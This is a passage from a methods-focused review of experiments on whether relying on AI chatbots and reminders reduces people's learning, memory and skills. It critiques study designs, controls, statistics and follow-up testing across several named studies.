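| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Only the recall score comes from an unaided test, because three of the four groups had the chatbot for some or all of the essay. When people had 30 minutes for the essay, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than those who never had it. Those who had it only at the start also remembered less, but this result was weaker (p < 0.1). When people had 10 minutes, all four groups remembered about equally little.

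The essay scores follow a different pattern. Having the chatbot from the start seems to help people who have 10 minutes and hold back people who have 30. The effect of the chatbot's timing depended on how long people had (p < 0.001), but the individual comparisons are less clear. With 10 minutes, the two groups that had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than the group that got it at the end, but not significantly higher than the group that never had it. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. The paper's abstract says that early access "impaired" performance when people had sufficient time, which is too strong a claim for the essay scores.

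The choice of unaided test also affects the conclusion. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered fewer of the documents than those who never had it, but were no worse at recognising facts from them. When judging whether eight statements about the case were true or false, they got 59% correct, compared with 58% for those who never had the chatbot. A researcher who used only these questions would have concluded that the chatbot did no harm.

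### Missed practice, frustration or lower effort?

Random assignment can show that the AI condition lowered people's scores, but not why. They may have missed practice, been frustrated at losing the AI, or stopped trying as hard. Missed practice would be a reason to worry about learners, whereas a few minutes of frustration would matter much less.

People who get answers from a chatbot solve fewer problems themselves, so they get less practice. This was a particular disadvantage in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, because the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice phase, and the second also included the sum 2/3 + 1/4. Anyone who had worked out that sum earlier had a head start over someone who had copied the answer. The website also showed the correct solution after a wrong answer, so people without AI probably saw more corrections.

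None of these studies included a third group that spent the practice phase on something unrelated, which would separate missed practice from other effects of using the AI. If the AI group did as well on the test as this third group, missed practice would be enough to explain the AI group's low score. If the AI group did worse, using the AI must have also hurt performance in some other way.

A test before the practice phase helps show whether people lost ability, but only if it is as hard as the final test. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 11 percentage points fewer problems on the final test than on the first. But the first test had only one-step problems, and two of the three final problems had more steps, so the drop does not show that these people got worse at fractions. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle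 before and after practice, and most of their participants improved. The lower scores of some AI users in that experiment are better described as slower learning than as lost ability.

Liu and colleagues told the AI group that some problems would come without AI, but then removed the assistant without warning. This may have frustrated people or broken their concentration. A good control would take something equally useful away from the other group, such as a calculator that handles fractions.

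In their second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the group without AI a sidebar and removed it before the test. The sidebar contained worked examples that people had already seen, or general tips about reading questions. This controls for a sudden change on the screen, but losing the sidebar is much less frustrating than losing an assistant that answers everything.

Researchers can also remove the AI earlier, so that any frustration has time to fade before the test. Zhi and colleagues did this, although for a different reason. In their 30-minute condition, people who had the chatbot for the first third worked without it for 20 minutes before the memory test, and they knew from the start when they would lose it. They still remembered less than people who never had it. People who had it for the last third lost it just before the test and remembered slightly more than the early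 group. If frustration lowered scores, the late group should have remembered less, but the difference between these two groups was small and may be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin did not control for the effect of losing the AI, but frustration is a less likely explanation for their result because participants knew about the quiz in advance and it was separate from the programming. Afterwards, some participants in the AI group said they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked.

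People may put in less effort once the AI is taken away. Liu and colleagues suggest that working by hand feels slower and harder after a chatbot has answered in seconds, and that people who never work through a problem alone don't find out what they can do. They treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But people who don't know how to solve a problem have more reason to skip it, so a high skip rate could also result from missed practice.

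Skipping does not explain the whole gap in scores. The researchers counted skipped fraction problems as wrong, but dividing the published average score by the share of problems attempted gives the success rate on attempted problems alone. In the second experiment, this rate was about 79% for the AI group (0.71 / 0.90) and 83% for the other group (0.77 / 0.93). In the first, it was 71% for the AI group and 83% for the other group. People who skip the problems they find hardest will look better by this measure.

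The best way to test the effort explanation would be to pay a random half of each group for every correct test answer. If the gap were much smaller among the people paid this way, lower effort would be a large part of the cause. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Zhi and colleagues paid people a fixed amount. Wu and colleagues offered everyone a bonus for good performance, so they could not compare people with and without one.

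The instructions in Liu and colleagues' second experiment may also have affected effort. The researchers encouraged the group without AI to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the other group to use the AI. People who already had written working in front of them were better prepared for the final problems. Giving both groups the same advice about pen and paper would remove this difference.

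### People who chose how to use the AI

Researchers often also compare people within the AI group by how they used the AI. At the end of their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
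| Had access but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked the AI for answers scored 24 percentage points lower than people who ignored it, but asking for answers may not have caused all of that difference. The researchers assigned only whether people had the AI, and participants chose how to use it. Someone who finds fractions difficult or boring is more likely to ask for answers, and might have scored lower anyway.

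The people who ignored the AI practised without help, much like the group with no access, yet scored 12 points higher on the test. Help from the AI cannot explain the difference, since they did not use it. More likely, people who choose not to use the AI are better at fractions or more willing to work at them. The four groups did not differ significantly on the first test, but it had only three easy problems, which is not enough to detect moderate differences in ability.

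Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Pattern | People | Time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
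| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code were the slowest and got the lowest quiz scores. Relying on the AI for this may have stopped them from learning. They may also have found the tasks hardest, and so needed more help, took longer and did badly on the quiz. The group had only four people, so the recordings are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

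Some researchers try to correct for such differences by comparing people who started at the same level. Wu and colleagues matched each of 24 heavy AI users with someone who had never asked for help and had been about equally fast and accurate before the practice phase. On the final test, the heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as their own matches.

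Matching makes this comparison more convincing, but it accounts only for what the researchers measured. Two people with the same starting score may differ in patience or in how much they want to learn. Some of the people who never asked for help could have used the AI and chose not to. They may be unusually determined, like the people who ignored it in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The alternative is to randomise how people use the AI. Hao (2025) describes a study that assigned 660 university students to no use, brief use or engaging use of ChatGPT for a course quiz. Because some students will not follow their instructions, the study estimates a *complier average causal effect*, which is the effect on people who use the AI as assigned because they were told to.

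A similar calculation gives a better estimate for Liu and colleagues' second experiment. If having the AI made no difference to people who used it for hints or ignored it, the whole 6-point gap between the randomised groups came from the 61% who mainly asked for answers. The effect on them would then be about 6 / 0.61, or 10 points, which is less than half the 24 points suggested by comparing them with people who ignored the AI. This estimate is still rough, because the 6-point gap is uncertain and hints may also have helped or harmed people.

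### Combining tests with behaviour logs

A test can show that people who used AI learned less, but not what they did differently. *Combining Structured Tasks and Behavioral Logs for Measuring AI's Impact on Cognition* (Zhi and Lee) proposes collecting both test results and *behaviour logs*, which are timed records of actions such as typing, opening a document or sending a prompt. The test measures the ability the researchers care about, and the logs suggest where in the task the AI made a difference.

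The city council experiment illustrates this. Copying probably isn't the main reason people who had the chatbot from the start did worse, since the logs showed that at most 15% of people in any group pasted any of its text into their essays. Among people who started on their own, those with 30 minutes made about two more arguments that did not appear in the chatbot's replies than those with 10 minutes. Among people who had the chatbot from the start, those with 30 minutes made almost no more of these arguments. With the longer limit, people who started on their own also went back to many more documents while writing, but people who had the chatbot from the start did not.

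Researchers can find a possible problem in the logs even when the scores look good. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote relatively good essays, but Zhi and Lee point out that they also relied on a narrow reading of the documents.

Logs are hard to interpret without a test, because the same action can have different causes. Someone who opens few documents while writing may be relying on the chatbot's summary, or may have read everything carefully beforehand. Zhi and Lee therefore count the documents people opened before they started writing separately from those they opened afterwards. A memory test also helps, since someone who read carefully should be able to say what the documents were about.

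Even together, the two kinds of data do not prove how the AI affected people. Zhi and colleagues randomised access to the chatbot, but participants decided how many documents to open. If those who opened fewer also remembered less, they may have been less interested in the task. To test whether reading fewer documents causes poorer memory, researchers could give everyone the chatbot and require a random half to reopen the documents before finishing their essays.

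Logs from the unaided test itself would also help show whether people tried. Liu and colleagues made limited use of timing by counting any reading answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. Recording the time spent on every test problem would separate people who skip a fraction problem immediately from those who work on it for three minutes and then give up. The published results count both as skips, but only the first suggests that the person did not try.

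## How can one tell whether someone offloads too much?

A test without the AI can show that people lost something by offloading, but they may have gained more than they lost. To say that someone offloads too much, a researcher needs a standard for the right amount. Psychologists who study reminders can set one because they award points for remembering things and can calculate whether setting reminders or relying on memory would score higher.

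### The optimal-reminders task

Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) introduced a harder version of the circle-dragging game from Boldt and Gilbert's experiment in *Optimal Use of Reminders*. As Engeler and Gilbert (2020) describe it in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, a new circle replaces each one that leaves the screen, and some new circles are blue, orange or pink for two seconds before they turn yellow. Participants must later drag these circles to the edge that matches their original colour. As in the earlier game, they can either rely on memory or set a reminder by immediately moving the circle next to its edge.

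In some rounds, participants choose between the two methods. Each coloured circle they get right earns 10 points if they rely on memory, or a smaller number, from 1 to 9, if they use reminders. In other rounds the experimenters impose one method, which shows how accurate each participant is with it. The two accuracies give the value at which both methods earn the same:

optimal indifference point = 10 × accuracy from memory / accuracy with reminders

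Suppose Priya gets 60% of the coloured circles right from memory and 96% with reminders. Her optimal indifference point is 10 × 0.60 / 0.96 = 6.25. If the experimenters offer 7 points, she earns an average of 0.96 × 7 = 6.72 points per circle with reminders, more than the 6 she would earn from memory. If they offer 6 points, she earns only 5.76 with reminders, so she should rely on memory.

The researchers then fit a curve to Priya's choices to find the value at which she actually switches. The *reminder bias* is the optimal value minus the actual one. If she switches at 4 points, her bias is 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, so she uses reminders too readily. For example, when the experimenters offer 5 points, she takes the reminders and earns 4.8 points per circle instead of the 6 she would earn without them. If she switched at 8, her bias would be −1.75 and she would be using reminders too little.

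Switching to reminders at 4 points would be exactly right for someone who remembers 38.4% of the circles, but slightly too late for someone who remembers only 30%. A count of reminders therefore cannot show whether a person uses too many. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment by Tsai and colleagues in which older adults set more reminders than younger adults but also had worse memories. Measured against their own optimal switching points, the younger adults used reminders too much, while the older adults showed no significant bias.

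### Confidence and the preference for reminders

On average, people use reminders more than they should in this task. In *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025) tested 600 people, who got 59.2% of the circles right from memory and 96.1% with reminders. The average bias toward reminders was 0.52 points. But the published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so if the scores follow a bell curve, roughly four in ten people used reminders too little.

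Confidence partly explains this. Boldt and Gilbert found that people who were less confident in their memory set more reminders, whatever their actual ability, even when nobody had suggested reminders. Many people also underestimate their memory. If Priya believed she would remember 50% of the circles instead of 60%, she would put her indifference point at 5.2 and wrongly accept reminders for 6 points.

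Boldt and colleagues report that underconfident people were more biased towards reminders, with a correlation of −0.2 between reminder bias and confidence relative to actual accuracy. This is hard to interpret because both scores use the same measurement of unaided accuracy. If Priya has a lucky run in the memory rounds, the researchers will overestimate her accuracy, which makes her look both more underconfident and more biased. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, recognised this problem in their own data, so they instead tested whether confidence predicted the point at which people switched, after accounting for the point at which they should have switched. It did in five of their six groups, where less confident people used more reminders.

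However, confidence cannot explain the whole bias. In one of Gilbert and colleagues' 2020 experiments, easy practice and encouraging feedback made a group overconfident. Overconfident people should use too few reminders, but this group still used too many. Sachdeva and Gilbert found that paying people for their performance reduced the bias but did not remove it. In their 2022 review, Gilbert and colleagues take this as evidence that people also choose reminders to avoid mental effort, since money makes them more willing to exert it. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* reports that describing the points as gains or losses also changed people's bias, independently of their confidence.

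People in this task use more reminders than would maximise their points, but this is too many only if points are what matters. If they dislike the effort of remembering, they may prefer to give up a point per circle for an easier task, in which case their "bias" may not be a mistake.

### Can training correct the bias?

If people offload too much because they misjudge their memory, correcting the misjudgement should help. Engeler and Gilbert had people predict their accuracy before each of nine practice rounds, then told them how they had done. The training removed their underconfidence, but they still used too many reminders and did not differ significantly from an untrained group in this respect.

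Ngai and Gilbert tried again with a shorter, revised version of the task and a £1 bonus for the top-scoring half of participants to motivate them. In their first experiment, with 164 people, half made predictions and received feedback in five practice rounds. That half's average bias was 0.81 points, compared with 1.60 for people who only practised.

The second experiment had 416 people in four groups, each of which received everything the previous group did plus one more element.

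| Training | Average reminder bias | Average distance from the optimal point |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| Plus predictions | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| Plus actual results | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| Plus a statement that they had over- or underestimated themselves | 1.13 | 1.99 |

The last column shows the size of the error regardless of direction. If one person switches two points too early and another two points too late, their average bias is zero, but each is two points from the optimum. Training that helps both equally would reduce their average distance from the optimum but leave their average bias unchanged.

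Ngai and Gilbert had named average bias as their measure in advance, but the groups did not differ significantly on it, and the fully trained group had the highest bias. Only the distance improved, and making predictions alone did not change it significantly. The group that also learned its results did better. Explicitly telling people that they had over- or underestimated themselves did not improve it further.

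Ngai and Gilbert overstate this result when they call it strong evidence that training improves the use of reminders. They did not preregister the analysis of distance. They also used a one-sided test to compare the fully trained group with the untrained one, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. Distance is still a sensible measure for training that aims to correct errors in both directions, and it also fell in the first experiment. The evidence that training improved people's judgement of their own memory is stronger. Before the main task, the fully trained group's predictions were wrong by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for the untrained group (p = 0.004).

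The task is better suited to comparing groups than to judging individuals. In Ngai and Gilbert's version, each person's unaided accuracy is estimated from only 20 circles. For someone whose true accuracy is 60%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, enough to move the optimal indifference point by more than one point. A person with an apparent bias of 1 may therefore have no bias.

In the LMU Munich fractions experiment (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Against Deskilling*), people asked AI for fewer complete answers when they received feedback on their own requests. But the experiment had no equivalent of the optimal indifference point, so it cannot show how many requests would have been right for each person.

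### Time, effort and the speedup illusion

Such a standard for AI could use time instead of points. Someone who only wants to finish quickly should use a chatbot when it takes less time than working alone. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people can tell when a chatbot saves time. The study used 24 tasks that each take less than five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medallist, finding spelling errors and summarising an article. Of the 1,237 participants, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take, and 836 did them, either alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

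People expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. Tasks took 57.8 seconds longer with AI than people had predicted, while predictions for working alone were accurate on average. The AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no significant difference on the easy ones. On one logic problem, people expected it to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer. GPT-4o's answers to this problem tended to be long and hard to understand.

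Yu and colleagues call this pattern the *speedup illusion*. They mostly had different people make the predictions and do the tasks, because thinking about a task beforehand might make someone faster at it. The 58 seconds is therefore a gap between two group averages and does not show how wrong any individual was. Everyone might have underestimated the time by 58 seconds, or half might have been right while the other half underestimated it by 116 seconds. The study also cannot show whether the people with the most exaggerated expectations use AI the most.

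The AI saved little time, but people who used it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time, which is plausible but untested. The people who made the predictions had not done the tasks, so any such confusion would have to come from their earlier experience with AI. But frequent AI users did not make larger errors.

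These results are a reason not to measure offloading by time. Suppose someone would need 90 seconds to summarise an article alone. With a chatbot, they spend 50 seconds writing a request and 40 seconds reading the reply. They have saved no time, but the AI has written the summary. Time on a task also includes waiting and typing, which may take little thought. In Yu and colleagues' data, time and felt effort correlated at only 0.26.

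Effort ratings would detect some of this offloading, but they too can mislead when people choose whether to use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a companion paper by the same team with 2,691 participants, AI users reported less effort than people working alone when the researchers decided who used AI (1.74 compared with 2.36). When participants decided for themselves, AI users reported slightly more mental effort (2.11 compared with 1.99). People may have turned to AI for the tasks they found hardest, which would hide any effort it saved them.

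Whether the participants used AI too much depends on what they wanted to save. On the easy tasks in the companion paper, people took an average of 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it. Yet people who were free to choose used AI on 38% of these tasks. That is too often for someone in a hurry, but someone who wants to think less may reasonably accept the extra ten seconds.

Using AI did not quickly correct people's expectations. In another experiment in the companion paper, some participants did two tasks with AI and others did them alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of later tasks in the same session, compared with 27.7% for the others. The first group was also less likely to think they could do those tasks faster on their own.

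### Finishing, learning and checking

The reasoning behind the optimal-reminders task also works for goals other than points or time, but someone has to decide what each goal is worth. Suppose a student can solve 60% of a set of problems alone and 96% with a chatbot, and each correct answer earns 10 marks. If she cares only about marks, she should use the chatbot, which earns her an average of 9.6 marks per problem instead of 6. If she also wants to learn, she should work alone when she values the practice at more than 3.6 marks per problem.

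The need to check the AI's work can also change how much someone should offload. Suppose that doing part of each problem herself takes the student time worth 3 marks and lets her catch half of the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot is wrong on 4% of problems, she catches an error in 2% of them, so the extra work is worthwhile if an undetected error would lose her more than 3 / 0.02 = 150 marks. A homework error would not be that serious, but a nurse's error in calculating a dose might be. Padmakumar and colleagues propose a similar limit for programmers, set at the offloading score above which they no longer understand their code well enough.

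Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, show how much the goal matters for a simple memory task. In each of three experiments, 172 people copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window to another on a tablet. They could see only one window at a time, so they had to either memorise several pictures or keep going back to look. Going back often is a form of offloading, since the screen stores the information. The researchers made some people wait two seconds each time they reopened the original, which led them to memorise more.

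The people who had to wait copied the pictures less efficiently but remembered them better in a surprise test. Frequent looking was therefore better for finishing quickly but worse for remembering. Offloading still harmed memory in the second experiment, where some participants knew about the test. But in the third, people who had to offload as much as possible avoided almost all of the memory loss if they knew a test was coming. The same amount of offloading can therefore harm learning or barely affect it, depending on whether people are trying to learn.

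Assignments with AI can show a similar conflict between goals. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students studied an unfamiliar topic for up to 35 minutes while writing an essay, then took a test without AI. Those who mainly had ChatGPT write for them scored 1.50 standard deviations above students without AI on the essay, but only 0.29 above them on the test. Those who mainly used ChatGPT for explanations scored 0.09 above students without AI on the essay and 0.34 above them on the test. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, and only about seven mainly had it write for them, so these figures are better as an illustration than as evidence of cause.

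### Limited capacity and lost practice

Some researchers think heavy offloading is often sensible. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) presents a computer model in which memory has limited room, so keeping one item in mind makes it harder to keep another. Setting a reminder takes a small physical action but almost no memory. The model weighs these demands against the value of remembering each item. Its best strategy matches several things people do, such as offloading more when they have more to remember or when their memory is poor. In this view, remembering feels effortful because it uses capacity that people could use for something else, so avoiding that effort is not just laziness.

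The 2022 review adds that people can suffer from offloading too little. In the 2020 experiments, participants forgot about 45% of items when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. Someone who refuses reminders to exercise their memory might miss appointments or medication. The review also argues that fears about long-term cognitive decline are based only on short-term evidence.

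The opposing argument is that people overlook the practice they give up. A reminder helps immediately, but the person may not notice the drawback until they have to manage without it. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports two experiments by Fellers and Storm in which people had to remember two extra actions during a word task, such as pressing the spacebar when they saw a three-syllable word. Some received an on-screen reminder for one of the actions. When everyone later repeated the task without reminders, those who had used them remembered less than those who had never had any.

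These experiments also challenge the idea that offloading frees capacity for other things. Having a reminder for one action did not help people remember the other action, and in the second experiment they remembered it less well. However, the review describes an experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert in which earlier use of reminders had no effect on later unaided memory, at least in the short term. The harm from lost practice may therefore depend on the task.

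Even when people lose practice, they may have decided the help is worth it. To show that they undervalue practice, researchers need evidence about what people expect. Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate how access to AI affected their scores on an unaided test a week later. Students who had not had access thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, while the actual effect was 3.9. But students who had had access estimated 3.0, so they did not overestimate the benefit on average.

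People may find it harder to judge how much they have just learned. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs that encouraged more thinking, with 85 participants. People who used the standard chatbot learned the least but felt that they understood the material well. A learner who feels this way would have little reason to ask for less help.

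A version of the optimal-reminders task could test directly whether people undervalue practice. Researchers could add a final round without reminders, make it worth many points, and tell a random half of participants how much practicing from memory in earlier rounds improves scores in the final one. If those participants then chose fewer reminders and earned more points overall, the others probably undervalued practice.

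## Do the effects of one session carry over to later ones?

A gap in test scores at the end of one session may shrink, last or grow before the next. Suppose two groups of students practise fractions, one with a chatbot and one without, and then take a test without AI. The group that practised alone scores 70% and the chatbot group 60%. A week later, before any more practice, they score 58% and 56% on another test, so the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2. The group that practised alone had learned more but also forgot more, and some of the chatbot group's trouble on the first day may have been frustration at losing the chatbot.

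The gap could also grow if the chatbot group keeps letting the chatbot do its practice. The table shows three hypothetical paths for the gap, in percentage points.

| | End of session 1 | Start of session 2 | Start of session 3 | Start of session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The gap lasts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The gap grows | 10 | 12 | 17 | 23 |

Researchers who stopped after the first session would publish the same result in every case.

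### What a cross-session claim needs

To show that offloading affects later sessions, researchers need to give unaided tests at the start of several sessions. Each test comes before that day's AI use, so that day's frustration or missed practice cannot affect the results. One test shows whether a gap in scores lasted until the next session, and several show whether it is growing or shrinking. The questions should be equally hard each time but not identical, because people may remember the old ones or look them up.

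Studies of carry-over also need a comparison group that works without AI for the whole period. Scores can change because people get bored, term ends or the new questions are harder. If the AI group falls from 70% to 62% over a month and the comparison group falls from 70% to 61%, AI probably didn't cause the drop.

The delay before a follow-up test has to suit the claim. Two days may be enough to find out whether students remember their homework, but not whether a doctor loses a skill over ten years of working with AI.

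Researchers also need to record participants' AI use between sessions. Suppose regular use lowers scores by 10 points, but 40% of the comparison group regularly use a chatbot at home and 20% of the AI group never use one. The share of users is then 80% in the AI group and 40% in the comparison group, so the expected gap in average scores is 4 points instead of 10.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes linking each person's usage records to unaided tests taken before and after a period of use. The change in ability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is the first score and K₁ the later one. The AI's effect is ΔK for the group that used AI minus ΔK for the group that didn't. For example, if scores rise from 50 to 58 with AI and from 50 to 65 without it, the effect is 8 − 15 = −7 points, even though both groups improved. The paper reports finding no study of general-purpose chatbots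 that links usage records to such tests at a meaningful scale.

Experiments that remove the AI and test people the same day have a comparison group but no delayed test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, whose results alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

### Tests after two days, a week and 45 days

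Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students up to 30 minutes for three short programming tasks. One group had ChatGPT, and the other had Google with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten questions about the tasks from memory, and answered them again 48 hours later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. The analysis covers 55 students.

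| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall on the same day | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The gap in recall between the two groups was 12 points at the end of the session and 13 points two days later. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot (p = 0.39), although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

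One question asked students to recall a line of their own code. Whether the gap between students with and without AI narrowed or widened depends on how recall is measured. The share who recalled a line accurately fell from 85% to 65% without AI and from 48% to 45% with it, narrowing the gap from 37 points to 20. But the share who could recall nothing stayed at 4% without AI and rose from 24% to 41% with it, widening the gap from 20 points to 37. Bergh and Vassar did not test these differences statistically.

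Answering the questions on the first day also gave both groups practice at remembering, which may have reduced how much they forgot. The questions were about work the students had just done, and a student can forget how her program handled an empty list and still be able to write another program. Asking everyone to write a new program without AI after 48 hours would have tested their skill more directly.

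Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards than a comparison group that averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the comparison group, which averaged 50.0%. The essays they wrote without AI at the second session were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

How much of the benefit lasted depends on the unit. The advantage on the tests shrank by nearly half in percentage points. In standard deviations it fell by only a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores on the second test were less spread out. Both figures are correct, so the same experiment could be reported as showing a fading benefit or a lasting one.

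Study time may help explain why the two experiments disagree. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups spent the same time learning on average. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students with ChatGPT spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with about 24 for students without it. The ChatGPT group may have remembered less partly because they finished sooner.

The longest delay between a session and a later test comes from a randomised trial by André Barcaui with 120 participants. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, describes them as college students who researched a topic for a presentation, some with a chatbot and some with traditional study methods. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later, which no participant had a reason to revise for. This is good evidence that a difference in what people learn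 can last for weeks, but the trial covered only one topic and does not show that the chatbot users became worse at learning later topics.

Other experiments have found no lasting difference. Bergh and Vassar describe one in which people learning introductory Python programmed better with AI during practice, but the AI did not significantly affect what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

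### The school trial

People often cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues as evidence of lasting harm. It involved about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a subsequent exam that everyone took without AI. These are relative changes, so a 17% fall would lower a class average of 60 to about 50.

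A third group used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, but their exam scores were not detectably different. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the gain in practice did not carry over to the exam.

The trial's size and school setting make it stronger than most online experiments. But students took each exam in the same class session as the practice it covered, so the 17% is a within-session result and could have shrunk or grown by the following week.

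### A month of repeated sessions

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested the same 67 people in three stages over a month. At each stage, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone, so the researchers had unaided scores from before and after the AI conversation at every stage.

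The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21%. In week 4, accuracy on the new items after the conversations was 15.3% lower than at the start of the study. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may eventually damage people's ability to detect misinformation.

The scores from before the conversations are better evidence on that question, and they did not change significantly. If people had lost ability between sessions, they should have scored worse as soon as they returned. The drop appeared only after they had talked to the chatbot, for up to nine rounds per item, so they may have been tired or less willing to make an effort by the last visit. The scores support the more modest conclusion that a month of conversations with the chatbot did not make people noticeably better at spotting fake news on their own.

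*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that the study had no group that went without AI for the month. Such a group would help explain the decline. The researchers split 49 news items among the three stages, and if the last set was harder, people who had never used the chatbot would also have done worse on it.

### Brain recordings over four sessions

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while people wrote essays. They looked mainly at *connectivity*, a statistical measure of how strongly the signals at two electrodes are related. For three sessions, 54 people in three groups of 18 wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote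 without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The four sessions took place over four months.

In the first three sessions, brain connectivity was strongest in people without tools and weakest in people with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. These results describe people during or just after tool use, so they don't show that the ChatGPT users had become less able to write without it.

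Only the fourth session could show whether anything carried over. Former ChatGPT users who now wrote alone had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency ranges, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were not fully engaged. But the session averaged only nine people per group. Everyone who had previously written without tools now had ChatGPT, so there was no group that had written alone in all four sessions to compare with the former ChatGPT users.

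*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants in the fourth session had already seen the essay prompts. People may need less effort to write about a familiar topic, whatever tool they used before. A group that kept the same tool and wrote on a familiar prompt would have controlled for this.

They also criticize the statistics and reporting. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. A "significant connection" in the study is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting these connections does not measure anyone's overall brain activity. Weaker connectivity could also come from shifts in attention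 or lower motivation.

One inconsistency affects the evidence for a lasting effect. According to the results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group in the fourth session, but according to the discussion, they quoted them less accurately.

The paper's abstract says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" over four months. Kosmyna was more cautious in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, which reports that the study cannot show whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term.

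Brain and body measurements can still be useful because they do not depend on what people say about their own effort, but they are fragile. Bergh and Vassar measured pupil size and heart rate during their programming tasks and found no significant difference between the groups in how either changed from task to task. Only about a third of the heart recordings passed quality checks.

### Evidence from hospitals and mathematics courses

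*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before an AI detection tool was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they had the tool for some patients but not others. They found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, a rate about a fifth lower than before.

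This evidence has advantages over an online experiment because the doctors already had the skill and used the AI in their real work for months. But the study is observational. The hospitals introduced the tool to all the doctors at once, so there was no comparison group without it. If the later patients were younger or healthier, the rate would have fallen anyway. According to Cash and colleagues, chance decided which patients the doctors examined with AI, but that makes patients comparable only with others from the same months, not with the earlier patients.

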